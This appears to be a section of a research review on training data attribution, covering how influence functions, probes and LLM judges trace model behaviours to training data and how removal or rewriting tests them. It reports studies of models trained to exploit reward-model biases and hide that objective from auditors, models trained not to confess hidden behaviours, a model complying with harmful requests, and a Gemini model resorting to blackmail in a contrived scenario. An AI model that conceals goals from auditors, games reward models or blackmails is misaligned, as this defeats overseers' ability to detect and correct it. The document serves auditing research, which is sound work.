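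- **A trained probe** learns from labelled examples, such as pairs of newsletters in which the AI reports or hides an error, and then scores the rest of the corpus.
- **Keyword search** ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with the query. It did well in Yu and colleagues' test because each invented function had a unique name, an advantage that a trait like honesty does not offer.

An LLM judge needs no access to the model. It reads each document and scores it against a written question, such as how strongly the document would encourage an AI to report errors that do not exist. The judge's confidence can be more useful than its verdict. Paulo and colleagues used the safety classifier WildGuard, which labelled all their examples of bad advice as unsafe. The probabilities behind those labels still helped show which examples contributed most to misalignment.

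A judge gives a document the same score whichever model trains on it, and can find only connections that a reader could make. It would probably find no link between old bird names and a claim that the United States has 38 states. Influence functions can in principle find such links because they use the model's own gradients.

The methods can therefore disagree for good reasons. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, scores from methods that used a vector mostly agreed more with one another than with scores from ordinary influence functions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view of influence. An auditor with limited time could start with the documents that an influence function ranks highly and a judge considers harmless. Some will be errors in the estimate, but others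 would be real causes that a reviewer would overlook, like the man in the desert.

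## Whether tracing finds the real cause

An attribution method ranks the training documents for any behaviour, even one that none of them caused. Researchers check these rankings mainly by planting a cause in the training data and seeing whether an auditor finds it, or by changing the top-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring whether the behaviour changes.

### A planted objective

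In March 2025, Anthropic reported a blind test of auditors. Researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide this. The training started with synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or include needless decimal places. Four human teams then investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

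Nobody can repeat such a test after learning the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes agents that could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use tools that read its activations. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and the activation tools were both key. Anthropic developed the agents on this task, so they might do worse on a new one.

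The data search had an advantage here because the documents state the biases outright. Such a search would help much less with a side effect like the one from old bird names, where no training example mentions the resulting behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. After the document stage, they trained it on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this stage, so the model could have learned about those five only from the documents. The model also came to exploit those five more often. Supervised finetuning on the high-scoring answers generalized less well to the omitted biases. But in Baines and colleagues' programming experiment, later training weakened the rules it did not demonstrate. The biases may have held up better because they all share one motive, pleasing the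 reward model, while the rules of a programming language are independent of one another.

At first, when asked about its odd habits, the model readily attributed them to biases in reward models and cited a University of Oxford study that appears in the documents. After the researchers trained it to conceal its objective, the model almost never disclosed it. One internal feature still linked the behaviour to its source, because it was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents. The researchers did not run a new audit, so they don't know whether this feature would have helped an auditor.

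Training on documents may leave clearer traces than training on demonstrations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of several copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They trained each copy on either 40,000 documents describing the behaviour or 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated it, and then trained every copy not to confess. An investigating agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With the best additional tool, another model wrote the openings of texts and the audited model continued them without any chat format. The agent then succeeded in 58% of attempts overall and more than 80% for the models trained on documents, perhaps because those models readily wrote more documents of the same kind.

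The agent never saw the training data, so these figures measure how easily an auditor can discover a behaviour, which has to happen before anyone can trace it. Released models go through much more later training than these models did, which could make the documents harder to extract.

### Removing suspects and retraining

OLMo 2 7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, learned a harmful behavior that nobody had intended to teach it. After supervised finetuning, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After training on preference data, it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words". Adding formatting instructions to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

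Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), traced this habit by comparing differences in activations. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which suggests the labels were swapped. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
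|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs helped less when an LLM judge or a gradient-based method chose them than when the activation method did, although both did better than the activation method at the smallest removal size. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge.

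Removing four models' answers worked best, but it may have removed far more data than the other methods. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would have involved at least one of the four. Some of the improvement could therefore come from doing less of the training that caused the problem.

Removing traced documents also reduces factual knowledge. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest for a set of facts and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, its accuracy on those facts fell by 30%. It fell by 46% when the ranking used their two corrections, which give more weight to the few tokens that carry a fact. A fact may depend on only a few documents that state it, which would make it easier to trace.

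### When every example is bad

Goodfire's data contained both good and bad lessons, but in the main experiments by Paulo and colleagues, every training example was bad advice, so a ranking could help only by finding the examples that did the most harm. They finetuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, used different methods to choose which fifth of the data to remove, and trained 12 models on each version.

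| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The influence scores therefore contained information that was mostly absent from the harmfulness ratings. Paulo and colleagues calculated the scores from the same questions they later used for testing, which could have made the scores look better than they were. But scores calculated from half of the questions worked as well when tested on all of them.

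The practical benefit was small, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after the most effective removal. Even training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. The scores made more difference when used to choose a small training set. Training on the most influential tenth of the data led to about 20 percentage points more misalignment than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth led to about 20 points less.

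The most influential examples also differed between models. On car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance alone does not explain the disagreement. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores generally gave worse results than filtering with OLMo's own, which is another reason not to rely on influence scores from a smaller model.

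Paulo and colleagues could not say what made an example influential. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but when an LLM judge scored examples on these and similar qualities, its scores predicted the effects of retraining less well than the influence scores did.

### A mixture with a known bad half

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) first tried their methods on an easy case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, finetuned a model on the mixture, and then removed the 6,000 examples each method ranked highest.

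| Method used to choose what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge did best because bad financial advice is easy to recognise. EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but it left twice as much misalignment. Unless this difference came from chance variation between training runs, the number of bad examples a method finds is a poor guide to how much its filtering will reduce misalignment.

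EK-FAC did better in a similar mixture that Paulo and colleagues tested. It made more mistakes than the safety classifier, which separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, but removing the data EK-FAC selected reduced misalignment at least as well. The two studies specified the behaviour in different ways, and a possible but untested explanation is that Paulo and colleagues' contrast between good and bad answers gave EK-FAC a better target.

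### Behaviours that survive removal

Rosser and Lee then studied seven habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after ordinary supervised finetuning, including using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They finetuned the model on 25,000 examples, ranked the examples for each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

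Removing the examples selected by any of the methods was generally no better than removing random ones, except for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less often. In one case, the retrained model did mention ethical theories less often, but only because it had failed to become much of an assistant, and it scored low on the other habits too. An auditor who measured only the target behaviour would have counted this as a success.

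Even after Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers out of the training text, the model used bold as often as before. This result is less certain than the others, because a reader who quickly tried to reproduce it found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it.

Rosser and Lee suggest that these failures happen because finetuning brings out an assistant character that the model already has. OLMo 3's midtraining includes instructions, reasoning and even data from an earlier assistant's finetuning. If the model learned there that assistants present both sides and use bold text, almost any examples of an assistant at work could bring out the whole set of habits.

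When the model was finetuned only on coding problems, all the habits except refusal appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture. Refusal returned when the examples ranked highest for it were added to the coding data. Refusal is therefore the clearest case of a habit that finetuning taught through identifiable examples.

Some of the other habits were already present before finetuning. The midtrained model often went off topic instead of answering, which hid these habits. When the researchers made its reasoning begin with "Okay," it behaved more like the finetuned model, and for several habits the difference between the two models disappeared.

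The habits could instead come from weak lessons spread across all the finetuning data, including the coding problems. To distinguish between the two explanations, Rosser and Lee started again from a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through midtraining. Targeted removal then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced less of the usual behaviour. Both results fit the idea that midtraining had formed the character. But a character formed before finetuning cannot explain everything, because in the midtrained model finetuning seemed to have taught the habit of validating feelings, and targeted removal still failed.

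The researchers also worked at a small scale, using a LoRA add-on and 1% of the full finetuning dataset. Their model gave usable answers on 49% of their tests, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3, so much of what they measured may be the model learning to answer questions at all. Full training might teach some of these habits more specifically, which could make them easier to remove, or it might repeat them so often that they become even harder to remove.

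### Replacing text instead of deleting it

A model can still learn the same behavior from the rest of the data after an example is removed, but replacing the example can teach it a different behavior. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* compares removal and replacement for traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised finetuning. These traits include blackmail in a contrived scenario and doubt that the year is 2026.

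The researchers finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from OLMo 3's data. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the model trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from two other models. The researchers then looked for small groups of requests that might be responsible. For doubts about the date, they selected the 734 requests where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

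| Selected requests | All other requests | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Yes |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as before |

The first two rows show that the selected requests mattered a great deal, but an auditor who only deleted them would have concluded that they did not. The remaining Gemini answers were enough to teach the trait, perhaps through milder versions of it or through the overall character they convey. The researchers do not know which.

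Gemini's answers to just 89 safety-related requests, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail too. The researchers doubt that subliminal learning explains these results, because the two Gemini models started from different parameters. Still, as in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, a trait of the model that wrote the data survived an attempt to filter it out.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes an earlier method, Infusion, that uses influence functions to choose training examples and alter them slightly. Infusion reliably changed the behaviour of image models, but in language models its effect faded with longer training. Replacing whole answers may have had a clearer effect on Gemini because it changes the examples much more.

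### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, a comparison from November 2026, finds that different attribution methods often pick out different documents. If they agreed, an auditor could have more confidence in the result even without retraining. The comparison covers 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's activations, a separate model's text embeddings, and shared words. It tests them on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, each finetuned on five datasets.

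Document rankings agreed moderately between methods in the same family but little between methods in different families. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, only the word-based and embedding methods predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy.

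The prediction test can overstate agreement between methods. For each question, the researchers fitted a formula that could reverse the first method's order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would score 100%. Gradient similarity and full influence functions predicted each other well, but their rankings were barely correlated. An auditor who replaced the slower method with the faster one could therefore remove different documents.

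The study did not retrain any models on edited data, so it cannot show which family is right. Goodfire's experiment suggests that the disagreement matters in practice. When the researchers used four ranking methods to identify the models that had contributed most of the harmful data, each method picked a different set of four models.

### Values spread over thousands of documents

The removal experiments used chats, preference pairs or factual documents, none of which describe an AI's character. Documents meant to teach a value may be even harder to trace because they are so repetitive, and a simple model shows why. Suppose the strength of a trait depends on the number n of documents that teach it as

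s(n) = 1 − e^(−n/2,000)

where 1 is full strength. With 40,000 documents, the trait is at practically full strength, and removing a tenth of them changes almost nothing. To halve it, the developer would have to remove all but about 1,390 documents, or 96.5% of the corpus.

In this model, the true leave-one-out effect of every document is close to zero, so even a perfect attribution method would find no document that matters much, and the ranking would mostly reflect noise. Real training may not follow this curve, but Paulo and colleagues' result with a random 5% of the data suggests that a lesson can reach full strength long before training has used all the examples.

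Testing whole groups of documents is more promising, if the developer tests the groups in combination. Suppose an AI bookkeeper starts to report errors that it never made, and either the newsletters or the short stories in its training corpus could have taught it to do this. The rates below are invented.

| Training documents | Reports of errors that never happened |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 0% |
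| Newsletters only | 30% |
| Stories only | 30% |
| Both groups | 30% |

Removing the newsletters or the stories alone has no effect, so an auditor who tested only removal would conclude that neither caused the habit. Yet adding either group to training that contains neither produces the whole habit. One way to divide the responsibility is the Shapley value, which averages each group's effect over the two orders in which a developer could add them. The newsletters contribute 30 points if added first and nothing if added second, for an average of 15, and so do the stories.

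Calculating it exactly takes a training run for every combination of groups, or 64 runs for six groups. That would cost about $36 million at the $570,000 estimated earlier for repeating Olmo 3's midtraining and post-training. A developer could instead test only the few groups that seem most suspicious, or use a small model, although the most influential documents may differ in a larger one.

Such groups are easy to form for synthetic documents, because a developer can record the part of the specification, the document type and the teacher model behind each text, then remove or replace all the texts that share one of these. Web text rarely has such records. Grouping by teacher would also show whether the habit came from a single teacher, which Goodfire's results suggest can happen.

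In the bookkeeper example, the Gemini results are a reason to rewrite the suspect newsletters rather than delete them, so that the assistant finds no errors in many of them. A second version of the corpus, with the same number of randomly chosen newsletters reworded but the assistant's conduct left unchanged, would show whether any improvement came from the new conduct or just from new text.

The developer also needs to train a control model without the synthetic documents. If the control model reports imaginary errors just as often, the documents may still produce the habit, but removing them will not eliminate it. The developer then also has to examine the finetuning chats and the character the model had before training on the corpus.
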